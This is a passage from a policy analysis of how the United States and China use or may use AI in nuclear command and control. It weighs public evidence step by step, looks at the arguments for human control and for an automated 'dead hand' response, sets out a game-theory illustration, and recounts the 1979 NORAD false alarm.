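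The Pentagon's account of the Chinese warning system does not mention AI. Some of the processing must be automatic, because nobody could watch raw infrared data from a large part of the globe and raise an alert within minutes, but fixed rules and thresholds could do that work. The case that the system uses machine learning is inferred from Chinese research. According to Saalman, the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, began developing deep learning for target recognition in 2015, along with sensors that combine data from several radars. The Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which are hard to track because they manoeuvre in flight. In 2022 a scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Chinese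 engineers are clearly interested in putting a trained model into missile warning and probably have the skill to do it, but whether they have done so is unknown.

The American record contains even less about AI at this step. Saalman lists no American programme that uses machine learning to judge whether a missile warning is real. The Pentagon has confirmed that it is modernising NC3 as a whole, which Hays (2026) describes in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. Engineers are only now replacing the system's many analogue parts with digital equipment, which Hays expects to be faster and more resilient but also more exposed to hacking and jamming. Because machine-learning programs need digital data, modernisation also removes a practical obstacle to using AI in missile warning, whether or not anyone in the Pentagon intends to do so.

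### Advising leaders and preparing options

Strategic Command has said more openly than any Chinese organisation that it wants AI to help its commanders decide. In his March 2025 testimony, General Cotton also said the command would need data scientists and advanced computing platforms at several classification levels for this. He hoped that digital engineering could help "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that the command had not yet put much machine learning into that architecture. Officials have therefore confirmed the plan, but not that AI is used in nuclear decisions, and Cotton did not say which products he had in mind or which steps they would serve.

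Saalman reports that the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, which manages the Air Force's nuclear equipment, lists several parts of the system as having potential for AI, including radio receivers and terminals, and the voice conferencing that connects the president with senior officers. AI on a conference line could have a modest use, such as cleaning up bad audio, or a more consequential one, such as providing a running summary for participants who join late. The list does not show which use is intended, or that the Air Force has added either.

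The Pentagon has gone further with general-purpose AI. In December 2024 it announced four pilot projects using the most advanced commercial models. The projects covered 15 kinds of work, including command and control, decision support and software development. The announcement did not describe any of the work as nuclear.

In June, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, told the defence publication War on the Rocks (2026) that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work had not stopped. The Pentagon was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for recent operations in Iran.

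Two outside experts made this judgement, and Cotton's testimony implies the same. But it is only partly reassuring because, as Shanahan pointed out, systems outside NC3 also inform the president. The intelligence tools the Pentagon used for Iran are such systems, and a nuclear crisis with China would probably grow out of a conventional one in which analysts were already using them.

The Chinese evidence at this step consists largely of contracts. Saalman takes most of her examples from a 2021 study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and most of those with dates are from 2020:

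| Buyer | What it ordered |
|---|---|
| Strategic Support Force | A system from Nanjing Glaucus-Tech that processes text in several languages |
| Strategic Support Force | Software from Beijing Uxsino that analyses geographical data |
| Strategic Support Force and institutes of a state-owned space company | Systems that merge data from several sources aboard satellites |
| Ground Force | Work from 4Paradigm, which sells an automated machine-learning platform for modelling and decision-making |
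| Ground Force | Two collections of data on foreign military equipment |

These are tools for reading large amounts of text and combining data from many sensors. Warning centres and nuclear staffs need to do both, and by one account cited by Saalman, Chinese warning data would go to joint command posts that also serve conventional forces. A tool that the Chinese military bought for ordinary operations could therefore contribute to a nuclear warning. This inference is weak, however, because the Rocket Force is not among these buyers and the Ground Force does not operate nuclear missiles. The orders for satellite data fusion are the most closely related to nuclear warning, because the Strategic Support Force ran most of China's military satellites at the time. But Beijing broke up that force in 2024, and the contracts date from 2020, before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what its successors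 use now.

More recent reports describe general military uses of AI. Saalman cites press accounts that the Chinese military uses Chinese company DeepSeek's models for non-combat support, and that Strategic Support Force researchers connected an experimental military AI to two commercial chatbots to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. A team at a military university has reportedly used AI to assist commanders in simulated battles. DataExa, a Chinese firm that supplies the military, has built an AI war-gaming program called AlphaWar. Planners could use such software to compare nuclear options, but no source in the survey reports that they have.

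In November 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Its main finding concerned Chinese fears of American AI (Stanciuc, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, 2026), but it also covered China's own work. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that Xi brought senior officials together in July 2026 to discuss military uses of AI. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) adds that he chaired the meeting. Both articles relied on the New York Times, so they are not independent evidence. The report suggests that military AI has the attention of Xi, who heads the Central Military Commission. Neither article mentions nuclear command as a topic of the meeting.

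Some Chinese military researchers are wary of such tools. Clubic describes a 2026 study in which two military institutes warned that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. According to Saalman, a former head of a Chinese research centre on cyberspace governance similarly argued that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could leave leaders doubting those systems in an emergency. These warnings show that some people inside the Chinese military's own institutes argue against relying on AI in nuclear decisions, though the warnings are not policy.

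Even so, the Chinese military was apparently still trying to acquire advanced Nvidia chips, according to a report to the U.S. Congress published on 18 November 2026 and mentioned by Clubic. Such chips can run any large model, so it is hard to infer from an order what the buyer plans to use them for.

### Connecting and protecting the networks

The American NC3 system is becoming harder to separate from the rest of the military. The Pentagon is building a network called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and some allied militaries. A ship's radar used to serve mainly the navy, but on the joint network its data could go to any commander who needs it. Software would help sort the much larger flow of information. Hays writes that NC3 modernisation must fit in with this network, and he warns the Pentagon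 not to let other modernisation goals weaken the safety and control of nuclear weapons.

Strategic Command's leaders have welcomed the connection. In October 2024 Cotton said that American superiority in AI allowed "a more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", which he thought would strengthen deterrence. But it is much less clear how closely engineers have connected the two networks so far, and they have not finished the joint network itself. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in April 2025 that further progress depended on a comprehensive framework.

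A connection between the joint network and nuclear command would help a president tell whether a missile warning came during a conventional battle, but it could also pass on errors. If an AI program on the joint network wrongly labelled a group of Chinese aircraft as nuclear bombers, officers in a nuclear command centre might see the label without knowing that a program had applied it.

The way the Pentagon divides responsibility makes this harder to manage. The Air Force treats its NC3 equipment as a weapon system in its own right, while the head of Strategic Command leads the whole enterprise with the help of a dedicated centre. Hays nevertheless finds that too many responsibilities remain spread among other organisations. Because several organisations buy parts of one system, there may be no complete list of where it uses machine learning, and without one, an instruction to keep a human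 in the loop is hard to enforce.

Scharre and Depp give NC3 cybersecurity as an example of nuclear AI on which work continues. Such software typically learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags departures from it, such as a terminal that suddenly contacts an unfamiliar machine. This is a sensible use, since digital equipment is easier to hack than the equipment it replaces, and an intruder could in principle forge a warning or block an order. The danger depends on how much the software may do on its own. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check if the software only alerts a technician, but software that can disconnect a suspicious terminal could cut off a launch centre or a warning radar during a crisis, when traffic would look nothing like the peacetime pattern it had learned. Scharre and Depp do not describe any particular product, so this use of AI counts as reported and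 its degree of autonomy is unknown.

China has reportedly bought a comparable system. In November 2020, the Strategic Support Force reportedly awarded the company EverSec a contract for an AI platform that detects cyber threats and gives early warning of them. Any use of the platform to protect nuclear communications is an inference. Chinese commanders have relied on an automated command network since the 1990s, as Cunningham describes, so they have as much reason to protect it as American commanders have to protect theirs.

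There is no public evidence that AI writes, authenticates or transmits nuclear orders in either country. The U.S. military has a simple reason to leave AI out, because ordinary rule-based software can compare the codes in a launch message without error, whereas a trained model would occasionally make a mistake.

### Weapons and warheads

The uses of AI that the American government documents in most detail are those least connected to the decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, released a strategy for using AI to design and manufacture them faster, simulate how they behave, and monitor them as they age. The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992, so its scientists depend on simulations to judge whether old warheads still work, and machine learning can make some of these simulations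 much faster.

The weapons laboratories have also adopted commercial models. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would get access to its latest models, and that it would work with Microsoft to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The partnership includes work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and on securing nuclear materials. Saalman also lists the Genesis Mission, a government programme from November 2025 that applies AI to several scientific fields, including nuclear fission and fusion.

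China's nearest equivalent to these laboratories is the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads. Researchers there have published work on generative AI, on deep learning for simulating the debris from very fast collisions, and on neural networks that analyse images of particles. The use of this research in warhead design is an inference, though a natural one given where the researchers work.

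Air forces use AI for maintenance too. At an American bomber base, drones have photographed the skin of B-52s so that crews can find damage faster and more safely. Saalman includes the B-52 because it can carry nuclear weapons. A missed crack could ground an aircraft or endanger its crew, but it is very unlikely to start a war.

There is almost no record of AI on American nuclear missiles themselves. Saalman found no explicit mention of it on the Trident missiles that submarines carry. She notes that the land-based Minuteman III has sophisticated navigation but does not learn or adapt. She also found no discussion of AI on China's submarine-launched missiles. Clubic reports that China's Rocket Force is studying how AI could help its ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past an enemy's defences. A missile that chose its own path around interceptors would be more likely to reach its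 target, but a person would already have decided to fire it.

Weapons that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead are harder cases. The United States has tested AI pilots in the X-62, a modified F-16 fighter, and the secretary of the Air Force rode in it during a mock dogfight in May 2024. A squadron commander has described the testing of a related set of F-16s as "human-on-the-loop", since a pilot on board monitors the software and can take over. The Pentagon accepts that arrangement for conventional flight but has promised a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Some F-16s can carry nuclear bombs, and if the Air Force ever put such software on them, it would need to decide which functions to switch off when they carry one. China would face the same problem with the DF-26 missile, which can carry either kind of warhead. Neither country is reported to have reached this point.

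### What the public evidence supports

Reading these findings along the whole chain shows how uneven the record is:

| Step | Best evidence for AI in the United States | Best evidence for AI in China |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack and confirming it | None beyond general potential | Related research reported; use inferred |
| Advising the leadership | Plan officially confirmed | General tools reported; nuclear use inferred |
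| Preparing strike options | None beyond general potential | War-gaming tools reported; nuclear use inferred |
| Protecting the network | Work reported in 2026 | One purchase reported; nuclear use inferred |
| Deciding to launch, and firing | None | None |
| Maintaining weapons and warheads | Use officially confirmed | Research confirmed; use inferred |

No public evidence shows that either country lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. There is evidence that AI has a growing role in the steps surrounding that decision, and it is stronger for the United States than for China. Philip Reiner, who wrote with Saltini on AI in nuclear command, drew the same distinction in the New York Times. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, he said that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything that informs a leader's decision whether to launch. His first claim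 is plausible, but open sources cannot prove it. His second goes somewhat beyond the public record, which contains plans and purchases for several of these steps but very few confirmed uses.

A lack of evidence is informative only if evidence would probably have come to light. An analyst might think there is a 5 per cent chance that a government has secretly given AI the power to launch nuclear weapons. If outsiders would have had a 50 per cent chance of discovering such a system by now, their failure to find one should lower the estimate to about 2.6 per cent. If they would have had only a 10 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 4.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a lack of evidence is less informative when a government is more secretive.

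Outsiders would be more likely to discover an American system than a Chinese one. Congress would have to fund it, contractors would recruit engineers to build it, and reporters and auditors follow the Pentagon closely. China's military faces no comparable scrutiny, and China does not even publish the route a launch order would take. Still, both governments would classify such a system heavily, and the Soviet Union operated Perimeter for years before Western analysts learned much about it.

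Some systems would also be harder to hide than others. To replace launch crews with software, a government would have to rebuild control centres, retrain or dismiss hundreds of officers, and test the result, and any of this might leak. But a few dozen people could install a trained model on a warning centre's existing computers, and the officers on duty would still sit at the same desks. The lack of evidence is therefore moderately reassuring about automated launch in the United States, less so about automated launch in China, and hardly reassuring about AI in either country's missile warning.

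## Reasons officials and strategists give for restraint without a treaty

If neither government lets AI decide on a nuclear launch, the simplest explanation is that neither wants to. Two American officials who worked on the policy have explained the U.S. reasons in some detail. China's leaders have not explained theirs, so outsiders have to infer them from the writings of Chinese military researchers and academics.

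### How the American policy came about

Pranay Vaddi was the senior director for arms control on President Biden's National Security Council. Chris McGuire worked for the commission that in 2021 recommended a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, and then at the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast interview, both describe the policy's origins.

In mid-2021 McGuire suggested that the government announce it would not use AI for nuclear decisions. He remembers that people from the Pentagon found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that. According to Vaddi, nuclear specialists felt they had more pressing problems, such as late and expensive modernisation programmes, and most did not see what AI would change. The sentence about a human in the loop went into the 2022 posture review, in a paragraph on unintended escalation. McGuire thinks it "slipped into the review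 almost because they had bigger fish to fry".

The Pentagon does not seem to have given up anything it wanted, because officials with plans to automate launch decisions would presumably have opposed the sentence. The lack of debate may also help explain why the review never defined which actions are "critical".

McGuire himself argues that removing the human from the decision to use nuclear weapons would add a lot of risk for very little benefit. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and he thinks the first use since then could lead to outcomes nobody intended. Automation would spare the president only a few very stressful minutes, and the United States has already planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders. Russia, in his view, has an automated system because its leaders do not trust their people to use the weapons. He sees no such reason for the United States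 to automate its chain of command, because an American president can expect officers to carry out an order.

The podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that many people favour human control because they hope an officer who doubts a warning or an order will hesitate. Vaddi replied that nuclear-armed states have worked to avoid relying on one person's refusal to turn a key, and that the whole system should keep anyone from being in that position. On this view, keeping people in the chain is valuable more because they check one another than because one of them might hesitate.

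Vaddi's main reason for restraint is that using nuclear weapons is a political decision. An adviser might tell the president that a strike will destroy certain targets and force the enemy to surrender. The president would still have to judge whether people in the other country would fight on, and what the consequences would be at home and abroad. If the decision were only a calculation, Vaddi says, the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without AI.

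McGuire's argument becomes weaker if AI becomes more reliable, because the added risk shrinks. Vaddi's would still apply even if AI were very accurate, at least as long as people think such a decision should come from someone who is politically accountable for it. He also limits his claim, saying it holds until AI agents can deal with the political side.

McGuire and Vaddi both see a role for AI in nuclear command. McGuire calls the idea of keeping it out "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning. Vaddi hopes that faster detection would give a president more time. He adds that in a nuclear war, software could also track minute by minute which targets had already been destroyed, which people would struggle to do. Without that tracking, a planner unsure whether a strike had hit a mobile launcher might assign two or three warheads to it.

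McGuire and Vaddi also accept that people may hand over more decisions once a nuclear war has begun. McGuire thinks AI would probably make many decisions at that point, perhaps including some about using nuclear weapons, "but not the initial one". Vaddi imagines a president approving a general option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find their own targets. No American nuclear weapon can do this today, but he is looking 30 years ahead. The posture review is stricter, because its promise applies "in all cases". McGuire would also rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because they would add so little. But he says the Pentagon is uneasy about setting further limits, since it expects automation to bring a large military advantage.

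The Trump administration has apparently kept the policy. Vaddi recalls that, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models, a Pentagon spokesperson said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons and that nobody was considering a change.

American officials spent a couple of years seeking a matching Chinese commitment. Vaddi counts getting the same words into both governments' accounts of the Lima meeting as a win, but adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". Saalman traces this language to the two governments' AI talks in May 2024.

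Neither Vaddi nor McGuire explains why Beijing accepted a commitment in November that it had reportedly turned down a few months earlier. The shorter wording probably helped. It left out the phrase about "informing and executing" the decision, so Chinese officials did not have to take a position on their warning systems or launch units.

### The case for an automated response

Some American strategists have doubted that a president will always have a few minutes to decide how to respond. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that new weapons were making the existing command system too slow. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive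 six minutes after launch, according to a RAND engineer they quote. Stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection until it was too late to respond.

Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the matching preapproved response and send the order. They distinguish this from the Soviet system Perimeter, which leaders would activate only if they feared losing command of their forces. The American system would assess each attack and select the response itself.

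They are less committed to this than their title suggests. They acknowledge that nobody could train such a system as engineers trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing itself repeatedly, because nuclear war offers no practice games. They expect AI to relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". They also list three alternatives:

- The United States could build forces that can absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains.
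- It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent.
- It could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they face the same time pressure and have a reason to negotiate.

They write that the government's choice among these is "not our primary concern". They mainly wanted to persuade readers that the modernisation programme did not solve the problem of shrinking time.

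O'Brien (2019) replied a month later, in *Whither Skynet?*, that this problem had hardly changed since the Cold War. Russia's Avangard, a glider that a missile releases at high speed, is harder to track than an ordinary warhead, but it is slower over a long flight, which gives leaders more warning. Russia's nuclear torpedo could destroy a port but could not reach Strategic Command, which is inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington have been a real danger for decades.

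He mainly argues that the United States can retaliate without reacting quickly, because some of its missile submarines are always at sea. The submarines would still need an order, so he suggests ways to keep someone alive who can give it, such as mobile command posts and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. The government could even send submarines out with a "letter of last resort", which British prime ministers write to tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The prime minister decides in advance, much as in Lowther and McGiffin's plan, but a commander reads the letter and acts on it after taking time to establish what has happened.

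O'Brien also doubts that the machine would work. A Go program always has complete information about the board, but in a crisis an adversary would feed false data to American sensors, and in a war it would destroy many of them. Engineers could design the system to tolerate missing or odd data, but it might then be no better than people at responding in time.

Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting the deaths of many Americans, perhaps including the leadership. But an automated response would not stop warheads already on their way. It could only launch American missiles before they were destroyed, or deter an enemy from attacking at all. If submarines already deter the enemy, automation would add little, so O'Brien has the stronger argument as long as the submarines stay hidden. McGuire is "profoundly worried" that they may not, because he expects better sensors and AI to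 make large vessels much easier to find. He would still build the new submarines but would not assume they are invulnerable.

### Chinese fears of American AI

The best recent evidence about Chinese thinking comes from Chris Buckley, the New York Times's chief China correspondent, who reviewed Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. Reports in other outlets agree on his main finding, that Chinese researchers fear American AI will make China's nuclear missiles easier to find and destroy.

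Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that if the United States built AI and other technologies into its nuclear decision-making, it could cut the process from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Clubic describes this as a scenario, and UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese report on the review, calls it hypothetical. Nobody has timed an American system that works this way.

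The starting figure of 15 to 30 minutes is also questionable. That is about how long a submarine-launched or land-based missile takes to reach its target, whereas the experts whom Knight-Boyle cites think a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Chinese researchers may have compared the length of a whole attack with the length of one part of the response. Software can also shorten only some of the steps, because the president would still have to listen to a briefing, choose an option and read out a code. To finish the process in 90 seconds, a government would probably have to drop the conference with advisers or have the president choose in advance, which is close to what Lowther and McGiffin proposed. A Chinese planner who takes the scenario literally therefore has little faith in the American promise to keep a human in the loop.

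Chinese strategists have a particular reason to worry about speed. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that Beijing expects AI to let the United States strike quickly whenever a Chinese weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move. A missile truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in 15 minutes but only 1.5 kilometres in 90 seconds. An American missile would still need time to reach the truck, so a faster decision would help mainly if the missile were already close by or could receive a new target position in flight. Whether AI can reliably find such trucks is disputed.

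Chinese concern appears to extend beyond two researchers. China's missile force pays close attention to U.S. Strategic Command's stated wish to use AI in its decisions, according to UDN. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Times that the risks are a major consideration in China's strategic thinking. He said China has to assess whether, in an extreme case, the United States could combine AI reconnaissance, precise strikes and missile defence to weaken China's ability to retaliate. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, said the American lead in advanced chips makes Beijing more anxious, Stanciuc reports.

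None of this proves that the United States can do what these researchers fear, and La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the review contains no official statement from Beijing. Fear of a disarming attack also does not directly explain why China would keep humans in charge of its own launches, because it could instead lead a government to fire faster. The Tsinghua researchers whose 2018 study Saalman summarises warned that leaders would feel more pressure to strike first, and that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems. A country might end up choosing between attacking too early and losing the war.

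The same researchers suggested ways for a threatened country to respond without automating anything. It could attack the enemy's sensors, feed misleading data to the enemy's AI, deceive the enemy about where its own missiles are, or build silos more likely to withstand an attack. The researchers recognised that these measures, while reducing the pressure to fire quickly, could also lead to misjudgement and accidental escalation.

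### False data, overtrust and party control

Chinese reasons for keeping people in charge are clearer in what researchers write about AI's failures. Besides the two military institutes that warned about false information, some Chinese researchers worry that commanders might trust automated assessments too much in a crisis, according to Actualno's *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian report on the Times review.

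These worries predate the current models. For *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a 2023 study for the European Leadership Network, Saltini commissioned reviews of the literature from China, France, Russia and Britain, then held confidential discussions with experts from all five recognised nuclear powers. Chinese analysts in her study worried about inaccurate or tampered data and shorter decision times, and thought AI was still too immature to support nuclear decisions. Chinese officials had not yet directly addressed nuclear uses of AI, but she found an informal consensus among policy experts, academics and some military officers that humans should have final authority.

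Saltini found that all five countries, not only China, recognised the risks of trusting AI too much and of someone corrupting its data. France worried less about AI itself than about other nuclear powers relying on it too much. Britain stressed accountability. Such worries apply to a government's own systems as well as its rival's, since a false warning could lead it to start a war that destroys its own country. They can therefore explain restraint that does not depend on what the rival does.

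Party control of the military may be another reason. Fiona Cunningham explains in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that the Chinese military belongs to the Communist Party, not the state, and ultimately guarantees the party's hold on power. A machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself would take the most important military decision away from the party's leaders. It would also be hard to reconcile with their long practice of storing warheads apart from missiles.

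Party control as a reason for restraint is an inference from how China organises its forces, and the official papers on military AI do not offer it. It is a good explanation for why China's leaders would reject a machine that launches on its own authority, but a poor one for why they would reject AI that strengthens their own control. McGuire attributes Russia's automated system to its leaders' distrust of their own people. Xi has removed two commanders of his missile force, so he may have similar doubts. A leader who distrusts his officers might want software that checks their reports or sends his orders straight to the launch units.

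### Why China resists limits on its arsenal

Fear of American AI better explains why China avoids a treaty. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China has about 620 warheads, still far fewer than the United States or Russia. La Nouvelle Tribune and Actualno report that worry about the vulnerability of this smaller force could make Beijing less willing to accept limits. Xi has not accepted Trump's calls for China to join arms control commitments.

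Improvements in American AI could make a warhead limit that once looked safe to China look dangerous, and Chinese leaders cannot be certain how good American AI is or will become. To use invented percentages, if an American first strike could destroy 90 per cent of 620 Chinese warheads, China would have 62 left. If AI raised the figure to 97 per cent, China would have only about 19 left, and it would need more than 2,000 warheads before the strike to have 62 afterwards.

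China's recent behaviour fits this reasoning. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine. Silos and submarines both give an attacker more places to search. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) uses Chinese sources to argue that since the 1960s leaders have based the size and shape of the force on their judgements about their main adversary. Many people in Washington instead think China is racing towards nuclear parity with the United States. If Zhang is right, improving the American ability to find missiles would give China a reason to build more of them.

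According to Saltini, China also says that nuclear-armed states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic assets, including nuclear forces. The United States has little reason to agree. Vaddi can imagine countries promising, in calmer times, not to threaten each other's missile submarines. But American strategy includes destroying an enemy's nuclear forces if a war begins, so Washington would want to be better than others at finding them and to keep that ability. The promise to keep humans in charge of the launch decision was probably easier for both governments to accept because it does not address this dispute.

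No official talks on AI in nuclear decisions have followed the Lima meeting, according to Clubic, and UDN reports that the leaders did not discuss the subject at their three-way summit in Shenzhen.

### An illustration with two states

A small example shows how two rivals without a treaty can both avoid automated launch but still adopt AI decision support. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

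Suppose automating launch benefits a state by 1, because it can be surer of retaliating, but the added accident risk harms that state by 5 and its rival by 4. A state that automates is then 4 worse off than if it refrains, whether or not its rival automates. Both states therefore refrain out of self-interest, even without a treaty, and each has a payoff of 0.

Suppose that AI decision support, by contrast, gives its user a benefit of 3 through faster and better information, and does 4 in harm to the rival, whose forces become easier to find and whose leaders have less time. For simplicity, the example assumes no harm to the user from accidents. Each state is 3 better off if it adopts the technology, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then gains 3 and loses 4, ending at −1, whereas both would have stayed at 0 if neither had adopted it.

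Finally, suppose a state fears that a surprise attack will kill its leaders before they can order a launch. Automated launch would then have a larger benefit, say 6 instead of 1. That exceeds the harm from accidents, which is 5, so the state automates.

| Choice | Result if the rival refrains | Result if the rival adopts the same technology |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain from automated launch | 0 | −4 |
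| Automate launch, benefit 1 | −4 | −8 |
| Refrain from decision support | 0 | −4 |
| Adopt decision support | 3 | −1 |
| Automate launch, benefit 6 | 1 | −3 |

In general, let *g* be the benefit to a state that adopts a technology, *a* the harm it suffers from its own accidents, and *h* the harm to its rival. A state acting alone adopts the technology if *g* is greater than *a*, and ignores *h* because that harm falls on the rival. If two similar states both adopt it, both are worse off when *g* is less than *a* + *h*. A binding limit would therefore help both when *g* lies between *a* and *a* + *h*. Automated launch, with a benefit of 1, is below this range, so the states need no treaty to avoid it. Decision support is inside the range because its benefit of 3 lies between 0 and 4.

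If both states fear losing their leaders, automated launch also falls within the range, since 6 lies between 5 and 9. Each would automate and end at −3, and both would gain from a ban. If only one state has this fear, it automates and ends at 1, while its rival refrains and ends at −4. A mutual ban would then offer the fearful state nothing, because its rival would refrain anyway.

The rival could still try to reduce the fear. Lowther and McGiffin write that once Washington knew about Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If Moscow believed the signal, it would have lowered the benefit of automation. The submarines and mobile command posts that O'Brien cites also lower that benefit for the United States. He disagrees with Lowther and McGiffin largely about whether the benefit to the United States is closer to 1 or to 6.

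Governments see a large benefit in AI decision support. Yuan (2026) writes that militaries with more advanced AI have a clear advantage over others, increasingly in nuclear forces as well. O'Brien, who firmly opposes automated launch, gives an example from 1962. American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. Before then, American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island without knowing that it probably held nuclear warheads. Software that connected the photographs in October could have prevented a catastrophe.

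The example is also weak because better information for one side could make both sides safer. The Tsinghua researchers similarly argued that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when rivals do not trust each other. Suppose decision support still harms the rival by 4 but also benefits it by 5, because the user becomes less likely to attack by mistake. Each state would then gain 3 from its own system and 1 from the other's, for a total of 4. They would need no treaty, and a ban would do harm. Whether decision support leaves both states better or worse off therefore depends on how they use it. It is much more likely to leave them worse off if they use it mainly to hunt for missiles than if they use it mainly to catch false alarms.

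### What stated motives can prove

Officials and researchers have reasons to present themselves well. Vaddi and McGuire helped make the policy they describe, and Vaddi now works at Sandia, a national laboratory involved in nuclear weapons. Chinese experts who speak to foreign colleagues may want to sound responsible. Military researchers may exaggerate a foreign threat to make their own projects seem more urgent, and a figure like 90 seconds would help them do that.

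McGuire says that the policy slipped through while the Pentagon was busy, although he could have claimed that the government reached it after long and careful thought. Vaddi does not call the Lima sentence an agreement, although he could have. Both accounts are more credible because they do not flatter the speaker. But both men have an interest in AI risk looking important, and McGuire's story makes him the one who saw the risk early.

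Texts written for use inside a military can be better evidence than speeches to foreigners. Cunningham points out that the Chinese military has to teach its officers, and that ordinary bookshops sold some of its textbooks at least until about ten years ago. It also has to reveal something about its nuclear forces to deter anyone. But she thinks outsiders cannot learn what Chinese leaders were thinking when they made a decision. Chinese writings on AI are also hard to interpret because Chinese researchers rely so much on Western studies. An article about overtrust in AI might express its author's worry about Chinese officers or simply repeat an American argument.

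A state's conduct is another check on its stated reasons, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. In November 2025 China said that it keeps its nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security". Liang (2026) cites this alongside the American claim that China has already put missiles in many of its new silos. A sceptic would conclude that the stated policy is false. Zhang's account also allows that Chinese leaders sincerely want the minimum but think it has risen because their adversary has changed.

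The promise to keep humans in charge is especially weak evidence of motive, because a government gives up so little by making it. In the two-player example, when the benefit is 1, a state that cares only about itself refrains from automated launch, and so does a state that cares about everyone's safety. Either would readily make the promise. A promise to limit something useful, such as software for finding the other side's missiles, would be much stronger evidence of a government's intentions. China has asked for a limit of that kind, but it would protect China's smaller force to America's disadvantage, so even this request does not show that Beijing puts shared safety first.

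## False alarms and automated launch systems since the Cold War

People who want to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions often cite cases in which an officer caught a warning system's mistake, but supporters of better early-warning software can cite the same cases, since machines raised the alarms. Both arguments depend on what the screens showed, what the officers could check it against, and how many minutes they had.

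### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint U.S.-Canadian warning command, worked inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers processed satellite and radar data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The escalating conference that General Kehler described had three formal levels at the time: a "missile display conference" among duty officers, a "threat assessment conference" with more senior people, and a "missile attack conference", the only one that would include the president.

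Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the U.S. missile warning system for the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), lists 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Officers called four threat assessment conferences in that period and no missile attack conferences.

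The earliest of the four came before dawn on 3 October 1979. A radar in Oregon indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast, and the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described how chilling it was to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. No second radar confirmed the track, so the duty officer did not bring in Brzezinski or the defense secretary. Odom noted that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

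Two days later, nobody knew what the radar had detected. Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported that a falling Soviet space object now seemed less likely and that the software was supposed to recognise such objects. Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

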